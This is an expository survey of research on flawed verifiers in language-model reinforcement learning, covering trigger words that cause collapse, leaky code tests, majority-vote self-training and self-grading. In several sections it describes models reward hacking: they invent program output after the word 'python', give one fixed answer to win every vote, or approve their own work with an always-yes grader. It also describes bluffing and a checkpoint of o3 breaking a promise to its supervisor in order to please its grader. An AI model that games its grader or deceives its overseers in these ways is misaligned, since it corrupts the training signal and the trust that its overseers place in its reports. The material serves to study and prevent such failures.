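Egashira and colleagues built systematic errors into a verifier so that they could track its mistakes throughout training. They distinguish the *verifier reward*, the average score that the policy is trained on, from the *oracle reward*, the average score a perfect verifier would give. The policy's task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. A program can generate any number of these problems and compute the answers, so the oracle reward is always available.

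Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the larger OLMo3-7B were trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four trajectories per problem. Both models started at roughly 20 percent accuracy. Besides random flips, the verifier could make four kinds of systematic error. Two were false negatives, rejecting right answers because of their formatting or because they were in English. The other two were false positives, accepting numbers close to the right answer or any output that contained a chosen word. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems, with one attempt at each.

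| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
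| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Systematic false negatives only delayed learning, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered them. This held even for the verifier that rejected every answer in English and so began with a false negative rate close to 1. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept answering in English but padded its answers with repeated words that made the language detector misclassify them.

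Systematic false positives did lasting damage. With the verifier that accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Almost every trajectory then earned the full reward, so advantages within each group were mostly zero and learning stalled. The "Certainly" runs stalled too, but the model's habit of opening with that word was harmless in itself, and its calculations were still mostly correct. Given 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained this way solved 90 percent of the problems, compared with 91 percent after training with a perfect verifier, but it solved them less reliably.

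The "python" trigger led the model to write something like a Python program, followed by an invented output, instead of calculating. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05. With sixteen attempts per problem, the model now solved only 4 percent of the problems, compared with 86 percent before any training.

Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger to explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse. They compute each output's advantage using a perfect verifier, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger. A positive value means outputs with the trigger tend to be better than others for the same problem. They tested the idea with 51 three-word phrases, training a separate OLMo model for each phrase with a verifier that accepted any output containing that phrase. Four of the results are typical.

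| Phrase | Outputs containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Rewarding a common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" repeated its instructions instead of answering. Rewarding phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, because the model could use them and still calculate. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage, such as "let me verify", did little harm and tended to disappear as the model learned to solve the problems.

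That last result suggests that the breezy-answer example, in which a bad style starts in just 1 percent of outputs and takes over, shouldn't be taken literally. A trigger has to appear often enough, and add enough reward, before the model learns a better way to earn that reward. In the same study, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so its training went normally. The original models also didn't exploit "python" when it guaranteed acceptance only half the time.

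The error rate at the start did not reliably predict final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses and cut its accepted range in half, keeping only the numbers on one side of the right answer. This verifier made strictly fewer errors, but accuracy ended up lower, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate, while accepting near misses on both sides rewards answers centred on the right one.

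Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to make most plateaus temporary, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases, the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

These experiments cover one arithmetic task with triggers the researchers chose, though the pattern also held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Gupta and Joshi describe similar collapses with verifiers nobody had sabotaged. In one by Zhao and colleagues, a language model judge overrated phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another by Li and colleagues, five of ten runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted.

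### Test suites with natural gaps

Test suites for code also have systematic errors, because an incorrect program that passes an incomplete suite once will pass it every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, 2026) measured how such gaps affect training. (Xinyu Zhang, who ran the five-round GSM8K experiments, is a different researcher.) The study used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests for each of those problems. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems, rewarding one set of runs with the original, leaky tests and the other with the MBPP+ tests. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the threshold for a meaningful difference before seeing the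 data.

The runs with leaky tests received 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 held-out problems, scored with the extra tests, they finished 0.20 points behind. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, below the preregistered threshold of 1.5. About 15 percent of the accepted programs failed the extra tests, and this share hardly changed during training.

Chuyifei Zhang checked all 2,821 accepted programs that had failed the extra tests and found that about 48 percent were wrong, with a confidence interval of 36 to 61 percent. The rest failed for other reasons, such as invalid inputs in the extra tests or time limits. The gaps in the leaky tests were concentrated in certain problems. An audit before training, which sampled 16 programs per problem, predicted fairly well where those tests would reward wrong code. On problems where the audit found gaps, 46 percent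 of accepted programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2 percent on other problems.

In a control experiment, Chuyifei Zhang tested whether training had taught the models these mistakes. Zhang took new samples from the Qwen model and two others as they were before any reinforcement learning, and kept the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of 11 problems with persistent false positives, the typical wrong output was at least as common in this filtered sample as among the false positives from the trained models. The leaky tests were therefore letting through mistakes that the models already made. Zhang also found no sign of programs built to cheat the tests. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another.

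This result is much milder than the collapse with "python". The training reward was inflated, but accepted errors didn't spread and accuracy on new problems barely fell. One likely reason is that no single trick worked on every problem. The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, while a wrong program usually passes only the tests for its own problem, so learning it does little to help the model pass others. A program also has to be nearly right to pass even three tests.

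The result has a narrow scope, though. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were short. Both sets of runs improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems, so bad rewards had little progress to undo, and a loss of 0.75 points would be between a quarter and a third of it. In a follow-up with the two other models, training for 800 steps didn't increase the share of accepted errors, but for one of them the test would probably have missed a rise of about four points.

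### Right answers from wrong reasoning

If the aim is sound reasoning, the lucky guesses that an answer key lets through are systematic errors too. Xinyu Zhang tested a stricter rule. A solution entered the training set only if it had the right answer and passed three further checks:

- A program recalculated every arithmetic expression it could find, and at least 80 percent had to be correct.
- No named quantity could change by more than half between mentions more than two steps apart.
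- Counts of people or objects had to be whole numbers and couldn't be negative.

In the first round, 84 percent of the solutions with right answers passed the arithmetic check, 87 percent the consistency check and 92 percent the check on counts. About 66 percent passed all three, and the rule discarded the rest. All five conditions started from the same Qwen3-4B-Thinking model, which scored 80.5 percent on GSM8K and 45.5 percent on MATH-500, a harder set of problems that Zhang never used for training.

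| Solutions used for training | Kept in round 1 | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 5 | MATH-500, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 7,473 | 82.1% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Those matching the majority answer | 47,561 | 84.0% | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Those with the right answer | 46,836 | 84.8% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Those with the right answer that passed the checks | 30,983 | 84.2% | 91.0% | 51.2% |
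| The same rule, plus preference training | – | 84.5% | 91.2% | 51.8% |

After one round, the plain answer key gave slightly higher accuracy than the stricter rule. Accuracy with the answer key then peaked at 86.6 percent in round 3 and fell, while accuracy with the stricter rule kept rising. This is expected if faulty reasoning does little harm at first and more as later rounds build on it. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since the stricter rule began with a third fewer solutions.

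The checks are a weak verifier. At the start, about a fifth of the solutions with right answers contained no expression that the program could read, and these passed the arithmetic check automatically. A solution with one error in five expressions also passed. The consistency check matches words literally, so it misses a quantity when its name changes. None of the checks can detect whether the model chose the right calculation, so a solution that correctly adds the wrong two numbers and later cancels the mistake could pass them all.

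The results also come from a single four-billion-parameter model. Zhang capped test answers at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length. Some early errors may have been answers that were cut off at this limit, in which case part of the improvement came from writing more concisely.

Other evidence also suggests that lucky guesses are common. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude to judge solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26 percent of those with right answers. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that the reasoning behind right answers was worse on problems the model rarely solved. On a group of hard problems that models failed to learn, the reasoning behind right answers stayed poor throughout reinforcement learning. This is a problem for GRPO because it gives its largest advantages to rare successes, which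 on hard problems are also the most likely to be lucky.

### Bad habits, bluffing and reward-seeking

A lucky guess can enter the training set without the model deceiving the verifier or having any information that its reasoning is faulty. Chuyifei Zhang compared the probabilities that models gave to their accepted wrong programs and to their right ones, to see whether the models could tell them apart. Among programs of similar length, the probabilities separated the two kinds barely better than chance. Zhang calls the wrong programs honest errors, although a model could hold information about a mistake that isn't reflected in these probabilities.

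The bluffing models came closer to deception. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. After one of the models had stopped giving honest answers, the probe could still recover the right answer from its activations. This rules out plain ignorance, but it doesn't establish an intention to deceive, because the reward favoured the wrong verdict whatever the model represented internally.

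*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, addresses the separate question of whether a model takes its grader into account. The grader is whatever scores or monitors the model's outputs, and the paper defines *reward-seeking* as representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what it rewards. A reward-seeking model looks the same as a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

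The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If the first copy then wrote more code in the first style than the second copy did, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. The opposing preferences matter because a model trained only on the grader's preference could reasonably treat it as the users' preference too.

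The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, all taken before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. Preferences among those three changed much less.

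In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then complete a coding task that required it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and leadership that wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when those preferences were reversed. An early checkpoint did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The late checkpoint's 87 percent was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty.

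The increase was smaller on two of the four main coding evaluations, and for some pairings the change was uncertain or slightly negative. The method also worked poorly on one of its test cases, a model trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader on three of the four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, and concluded that this didn't explain the trend.

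Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was only 15 points in the cheating version, compared with 2 in the original. The researchers point out that cheating and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model may have learned to always skip difficult tests without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeking model may behave well because it predicts that the grader rewards good behaviour.

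The difference matters when a developer repairs a weak verifier. If a model has only learned to write "python", the repair removes the reward for that habit. A reward-seeking model could instead look for another loophole, including one it never encountered in training.

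## Self-confirmation when the model judges its own answers

When a model judges its own answers, it mostly makes the same errors as a judge that it makes as a solver, so the mistakes it makes most often are also the ones it is most likely to approve. A policy trained against a separate verifier can exploit the verifier's errors only after it happens to produce an output that triggers them, which is why the "python" trigger had no effect on a model that never wrote the word.

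A *self-confirmation loop* is a training loop in which an answer's reward rises with the probability the model gives it, and training on that reward raises the probability further, even when the answer is wrong. When a model hacks the reward from an outside judge, the judge's errors stay fixed while the model learns to exploit them, and a developer who finds the errors can repair the judge without changing the model. When the reward comes from a vote among the model's own answers, there is no separate judge to repair, and the errors change whenever the model does.

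### A wrong majority on one prompt

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Ten of the answers are the same wrong number, four are right, and the other two are wrong in different ways. A majority vote gives a reward of 1 to the ten matching wrong answers and 0 to the rest, including the four right ones, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong, an error rate of 0.875.

A gentler rule, frequency reward, pays each answer its share of the vote. The common wrong answer then earns 10 ÷ 16 = 0.625, the right answer 0.25 and each stray answer 0.0625. The average distance from the true rewards is

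(10 × 0.625 + 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.0625) ÷ 16 = 0.59.

Under GRPO, each right answer gets an advantage of −0.96 with frequency reward and −1.29 with voting, so both rules make it less likely, though the error is smaller with frequency reward. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* that when the majority answer is wrong and the right answer is the second most common, frequency reward gives advantages closer to the true ones than voting does.

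If the ten matching answers are right and the four are wrong, voting does better. It makes no errors, while frequency reward gives the right answers less than full reward and the wrong ones some reward.

| The 16 answers | Error, voting | Error, frequency | TPR, voting | FPR, voting | J, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong and alike, 4 right, 2 stray | 0.875 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| 10 right, 4 wrong and alike, 2 stray | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

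Leaving ties aside, J under voting is 1 when the majority answer to a prompt is right, which makes the vote a perfect verifier for that prompt, and negative when the majority answer is wrong. Wrong answers spread when J is negative, so voting should push the model towards its initial majority answer on each prompt, whether or not that answer is right. This model is simplified because it assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others.

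In this model, voting can raise overall accuracy while eliminating the right answers to some questions. If 80 of 100 prompts are like the second row of the table and 20 are like the first, accuracy starts at 55 percent. If every prompt ends at its starting majority, accuracy rises to 80 percent and stops there. The right answers to the other 20 prompts, which made up a quarter of the outputs for those prompts at the start, disappear. A developer who calculated J over all the outputs together would get a respectable 0.63 and could miss that J is −0.83 on those 20 prompts.

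He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a formal version of this result. They assume that the majority answer to a prompt never changes and that every update makes it more common, and conclude that the policy ends up giving only that answer. In their model, a penalty of strength β keeps each new policy close to the previous one, so an update can multiply the odds of the majority answer by at most e^(1/β). With β at 1, the majority answer's share would grow from 10 in 16 to 82 percent after one full update and 92 percent after two. Real updates achieve only part of this increase. A penalty tied to the original model instead of the previous one would stop the process early.

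In one experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. The model's most likely answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's initial preference.

Tan and colleagues saw a similar pattern across a whole test set. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by majority vote on arithmetic problems generated for the study, which the model could not have memorised. Its average accuracy rose from 41.5 to 57.4 percent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2 to 60.2 percent. The two figures were now nearly equal, so the model solved most problems either nearly every time or never. When trained with true labels, the model reached an average accuracy of 93.2 percent and solved 95.5 percent of problems at least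 once.

### Measuring the loop

Tan and colleagues define three measures of what goes wrong. Write r for the reward used in training, r\* for the true reward, and r̃ for the reward the policy would give if it judged the output only by its own answers. Then

- reward noise = average of |r − r\*|,
- self-feedback bias = 1 − average of |r − r̃|,
- symmetry bias = FN ÷ FP − p ÷ (1 − p).

Reward noise is the error calculated above. Self-feedback bias measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own judgment. It is 1 when a single model trains on its own votes, because r and r̃ are then the same. In the last formula, FN is the average amount by which rewards fall below the true rewards, FP is the average amount by which they exceed the true rewards, and p is the share of outputs that are correct. Random flips in the reward would affect correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate, so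 FN ÷ FP would equal p ÷ (1 − p). A negative symmetry bias means the verifier over-rewards more than random flips would.

For the prompt with the wrong majority, the measures are 0.875, 1 and 0.40 − 0.33 = +0.07. The last figure, the symmetry bias, is positive even though voting over-rewards ten answers and under-rewards only four, because wrong answers outnumber right ones three to one on that prompt and random flips would over-reward even more lopsidedly. Voting can't produce a negative value on any single prompt. It over-rewards because it errs only on prompts where right answers are scarce, and this skew appears only when the calculation covers many prompts. Over the 100 prompts above, FN ÷ FP is still 0.40, but right outputs outnumber wrong ones, so random flips would give 1.22 and the symmetry bias is −0.82.

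To separate the effects of the three quantities, Tan and colleagues corrupted the true rewards on the arithmetic problems in controlled ways. They flipped rewards at random to add noise, flipped the rewards of right and wrong outputs at different rates to change the balance, and tied rewards to the model's current predictions to strengthen the coupling. More noise slowed training, lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. Stronger coupling amplified the majority answer, which helped on prompts where that answer was right and hurt on the rest. At the same noise level, errors that depended on the policy did substantially more harm than errors that didn't.

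Over-reward also did more harm than under-reward when total noise was held constant. Rewarding a wrong answer gives it a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely, whereas failing to reward a right answer weakens the push towards right answers. Both errors add a component to the update that is nearly perpendicular to the correct direction, which wastes part of each step.

Tan and colleagues also tested the effect of correcting the errors that voting makes in practice. Majority-vote training on the arithmetic problems ended at 57.6 percent accuracy. Correcting a random 10 percent of the false positives during training raised this to 66.6 percent. Correcting 30 percent raised it to 75.4, half to 83.1 and all of them to 96.0. Correcting every false negative, but no false positives, raised it to only 74.8. This test shows which kind of error does more harm in total, but voting may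 produce more false positives than false negatives, as it does on the example prompt. The comparison at constant noise is therefore better evidence that each false positive does more harm than each false negative. The nine-point gain from correcting one in ten false positives also suggests that even a small number of true labels helps considerably.

### Two copies instead of one

Tan and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), makes the reward depend less on any one policy. In its standard form, two copies of the starting model each write eight answers to a question. The vote counts all 16 answers, and each copy trains on its own share of the questions, so the copies gradually diverge.

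The reward for an answer is a mixture of the two rules above,

reward = α × voting reward + (1 − α) × frequency reward,

where α is the ensemble's confidence in the winning answer. A confident ensemble therefore behaves like a majority vote, while an uncertain one leaves some credit for minority answers that may be right. RLER also trains on fewer copies of the winning answer when confidence is low. On prompts with a wrong majority, this selection cut reward noise from 65.5 to 50.5 percent. After training, the copies are merged into a single model by combining their weights, so using it costs no more than before.

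The main comparison uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, and tested on six sets of math problems. The last column of the table shows Pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Solved within 8 attempts | Change in the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% | |
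| The model grades its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% | −32.3 |
| Frequency | 27.1% | 31.6% | −23.2 |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% | −7.7 |
| Ensemble (RLER) | 37.5% | 52.8% | −2.0 |
| True labels | 38.9% | 55.5% | +0.7 |

Every reward without true labels reduced the number of problems the model could solve within eight attempts, even when the reward raised its average score. Frequency reward did worse than voting, although its errors were smaller when the majority answer was wrong. Its errors when the majority answer was right may partly explain this. For the two example prompts, voting has the lower average error unless more than half of the majority answers are wrong.

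The best competing method without labels, *Co-rewarding* (2025), also takes votes on rephrased versions of each question. It averaged 35.3 percent, 2.2 points below RLER. Most of RLER's advantage appears to come from the ensemble. On the arithmetic problems, a plain vote within one model scored 57.4 percent, a plain vote across an ensemble scored 67.6, and the full method scored 71.5.

A majority vote can cancel only the mistakes that the copies don't share, and the copies start out identical, so at first they share every mistake. During training on the competition problems, the pooled majority's advantage over the average copy grew from 0.5 points to 4.9, then shrank to 2.1 by the end. The near match with true labels also doesn't hold on the arithmetic problems, where even four copies finished about 22 points behind training with true labels.

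### From agreement to collapse

Long training runs often end with accuracy much lower than that of the model's majority answers at the start of training. The simplified model predicts that accuracy will rise to that level and stay there.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over 32 answers per problem, using three collections of math problems. At its peak, each run roughly doubled the model's starting accuracy on three held-out competition sets. On two of the collections, voting matched the peak accuracy of training with true labels. On DAPO, the hardest collection, it reached about three quarters of the accuracy achieved with true labels. Accuracy there peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while training with true labels kept improving. A run on the easier MATH collection also collapsed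 when it continued past two passes through the data.

As accuracy fell, the reward and the policy's distance from the original model both jumped. The collapsed model produced essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Because the reward is based on a vote, all 32 outputs earn the full reward if they agree, so the model can earn it on every prompt by giving one fixed answer, without doing any mathematics.

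At this point, self-confirmation has turned into reward hacking. The model now exploits the voting rule, with a trick that works as widely as "python" did, instead of amplifying the answer it already favored for each question. The collapse also breaks the assumption in He and colleagues' proof that each prompt's majority answer never changes, so accuracy can fall below the level the proof implies.

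The same rise and fall appeared when He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards based on the agreement among its answers or its confidence in them. Adjusting the training settings delayed the fall but rarely prevented it, and even the most stable combination of settings for voting led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an output produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding average certainty per token produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Training with voting deteriorated more gradually. *Co-rewarding* reports sharp declines under voting in three more Qwen settings.

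Rewards can also become less accurate before any majority answer changes. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tracked majority-vote training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. About 70 percent of the majority answers were correct throughout, but the share of correct individual rewards fell from about 95 to 80 percent.

In a variation on the earlier example, three of 16 answers share a wrong number, one is right, and the other 12 are all wrong in different ways. The vote picks the wrong number but misjudges only four answers, because it correctly gives the 12 scattered answers no reward. Those scattered answers disappear as training concentrates the model's answers. If the prompt comes to resemble the one with ten matching wrong answers and four right ones, the same wrong label misjudges 14 of 16. A wrong majority is therefore fairly harmless while the model is unsure and becomes more harmful as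 the model grows confident.

Shafayat and colleagues tested whether the collapse occurs because the majority vote changes during training. They collected majority answers from the original model once, stored them, and trained against those fixed labels. Training was much more stable than with live votes, and accuracy was comparable, as expected if the collapse depends on the policy setting its own target. Because the stored labels differ from question to question, a policy that gives the same answer to every question receives little reward. Errors in the stored labels remain, but the policy can't add new ones.

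Other precautions worked by limiting how far the loop could run. Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse over three passes through the data. Stopping early also prevented it, and true labels on one percent of the problems were enough to identify when performance peaked. Dataset size matters too. In runs of 600 steps each, He and colleagues saw no collapse when training on 32 or 128 problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set lets the model settle on an answer to each problem without changing its general behaviour. This may be why Zuo and colleagues could train on competition questions by majority vote without ruining the model, since a contest such as AIME 2024 has only 30 questions.

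### One set of weights as writer and grader

A model that grades its own responses individually can inflate its reward without making its answers more alike. The expected reward is the average grade, weighted by the probability of each response. When the grader is a separate model, training can change only the probabilities. When the same weights produce both the responses and the grades, training can also change the grades, so the reward can rise even if the responses stay the same.

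Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied this arrangement at the AI company Cohere. The model had to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". A checklist turned the requirements into yes-or-no questions, and the reward was based on the share answered yes. A response that meets two of the three requirements should score two thirds, but a grader that says yes to everything would give it full marks.

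Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on its own grades without safeguards. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent over 400 steps. They call this failure *always-yes collapse* and give two causes. One is that the writer and grader have the same biases, so the grader tends to be overconfident about exactly the responses the writer produces most readily. The other is that the writer and grader share an update, which does not favour better responses over more generous grades when both raise the reward.

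In a control experiment, Dash and colleagues used the original model as a fixed grader for 200 steps. The trained policy scored 73.8 percent, almost the same as before training. The biases shared by the grader and the policy were therefore enough on their own to prevent improvement, but the large loss appeared only when the grader changed along with the policy. The runs differed in length, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

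To correct this, they also train the model as a grader on examples with known labels, which give it a standard that doesn't come from its own outputs. They include the model's own recent responses in this training, but only those that get a clear verdict when graded repeatedly. Finally, they add a penalty that lowers the rate of yes votes on responses that failed the checklist overall but still received some, to keep generous grading from spreading.

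With known labels, three votes per question and a mild penalty, the model reached 75.6 percent. Adding its own recent responses raised this to 76.3, and taking eight votes raised it to 77.0. A stronger penalty gave only 74.8, probably because it also suppressed deserved approvals. These runs lasted 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so it is unclear whether the correction holds up over longer training. The gain of three points is also small compared with the gain from a stronger outside grader. The same policy reached 85.0 percent after 500 steps with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and 88.9 with the rule-based program.

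Self-grading can do better when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He et al. used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination takes search, but checking one takes only a line of arithmetic. Around step 200, the model's self-awarded rewards became less accurate as it began to exploit its own grading. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version improved from above 60 percent to over 80 percent with either of two grading prompts, while the base version improved with only one.

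Pan and colleagues tried to improve the self-grader using votes alone. They had one model alternate between solving problems and checking solutions, and trained the checker to accept the majority answer and reject the rarest one. If the checker rejected most of the solutions that reached a question's majority answer, they dropped the question from training. In the run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of remaining questions whose majority answer was correct rose from 75 to 88 percent, while under plain voting it stayed near 70 percent.

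First-attempt accuracy was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with plain voting, averaged over four benchmarks for each of three models. Letting the model revise solutions it had rejected increased the gain to 4.7 to 5.9 points, depending on the model. The checker had apparently learned something about sound reasoning that the vote on a particular question didn't contain, possibly because the majorities were right often enough across the dataset to teach it what correct solutions look like.

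### Why wrong votes can still help

The simplified model is incomplete if lessons from one question carry over to another. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) challenge it directly on this basis in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step adds up the updates from many prompts and applies the total to one set of weights. They found that, at ordinary batch sizes, a prompt's own update accounts for less than one percent of the change in the language model's output on that prompt. A wrong vote therefore hardly affects even its own question unless other wrong votes shift the weights in the same direction.

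Whether the errors cancel depends on whether their pushes point in the same direction. A hundred pushes of size one add up to 100 if they share a direction, but only to about ten, the square root of their number, if their directions are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues found that the pushes from true labels had a clear component in common, while the errors introduced by wrong votes were about as unrelated to one another as pushes from random rewards. In one batch of 256 prompts, the majority vote was wrong on 76, but the combined voting update still nudged the model towards the right answer on 82 percent of them.

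They then kept the error rate the same and changed only the pattern of errors. Flipping about 20 percent of true rewards at random did not change the expected direction of the update. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced the update's cosine similarity with the correct direction to 0.29, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the rule flipped 31 percent, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. This agrees with the earlier evidence that systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones, and suggests that the danger comes from errors shared across many prompts.

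The effect also showed up on problems outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. The model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them before training. After 20 steps it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would change through sampling luck. A theoretical model in which the answers to each prompt only move towards their starting majority can't produce this result.

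The gains were still smaller than with true labels. Over all of MATH-500, the share of problems where the majority answer was correct rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with voting and to 84.5 percent with true labels. Errors from successive steps were also slightly aligned, so they built up faster than unrelated errors would. The run lasted only 20 steps, while the collapses described above mostly took hundreds, by which time the model had found behaviour that was rewarded on every prompt. Cancellation can explain the early gains, but it doesn't rule out a later collapse.

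Wilson and colleagues found that labels stored from the original model were nearly as accurate as live votes but delivered much less of the correct update. This result conflicts more directly with Shafayat and colleagues, who found that stored labels worked about as well as live votes and were safer. However, Wilson and colleagues examined individual updates, while Shafayat and colleagues measured accuracy over long training. A model may therefore learn less per step from stored labels, but they may still be the better choice for a long run.

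He et al. report an extreme case of wrong votes helping. They chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, trained the model on those answers, and found that its accuracy rose on two separate math competitions. The labels can't have taught the model the right answers to the training problems. Training probably made it give its preferred answer more often, which helps on any problem where that answer is already right.

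The same explanation may account for part of the success of *spurious rewards*, which have little or no connection with correctness. For example, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a benchmark it had probably already seen. But when Tan and colleagues tried random rewards on their newly generated arithmetic problems, a Qwen model did not improve and sometimes got worse. Spurious rewards seem to help only when they can bring out something useful that the model learned in pretraining.

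In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (April 2026) examined the role of pretraining across math, science and graph problems. They reported that majority voting helped only the models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed to a single output after 500 steps. Rewarding the model's certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried.

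They also replaced true labels with the model's own most common wrong answer, the label a majority vote would supply when the majority is wrong. On math and science, Qwen models kept improving with up to 70 percent of the labels replaced. Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong. On math, Llama's training reward was almost the same however many labels were wrong, so the model evidently learned wrong answers as easily as right ones.

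The models differed in how soon the training reward *saturated*, or came within one percent of its highest value. When trained on eight math problems with true labels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 by then. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation. In evaluations by a language model, Llama's math reasoning often failed to support its answers even when they were right, so its reward could rise quickly without much improvement in its reasoning.

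To test whether preparation before reinforcement learning could change this, they trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on about 43,500 problems with full reasoning written out. After both steps, majority-vote training raised its accuracy on math and on science problems outside the training domain. Voting brought no such gain when the model received the same extra text but was fine-tuned only on final solutions. The reasoning examples must have supplied something that agreement among the model's answers could not, though they may also have made its majority answers correct more often, which alone would make voting a better verifier.

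## What drifts over repeated rounds of self-training

Every round of self-training changes the policy, which can cause problems even when the verifier makes no mistakes. *Distribution drift* is a growing mismatch between the policy's outputs and something they used to match. There are three kinds, and each can grow independently.

| The policy's outputs no longer match | Sign |
|---|---|
| The stored training data | The current policy gives stored trajectories much higher or lower probabilities than the policy that wrote them |
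| The outputs on which the verifier was reliable | The verifier reward keeps rising while an independent check of new outputs stays flat or falls |
| The starting model's outputs | The KL divergence from the starting model keeps growing |

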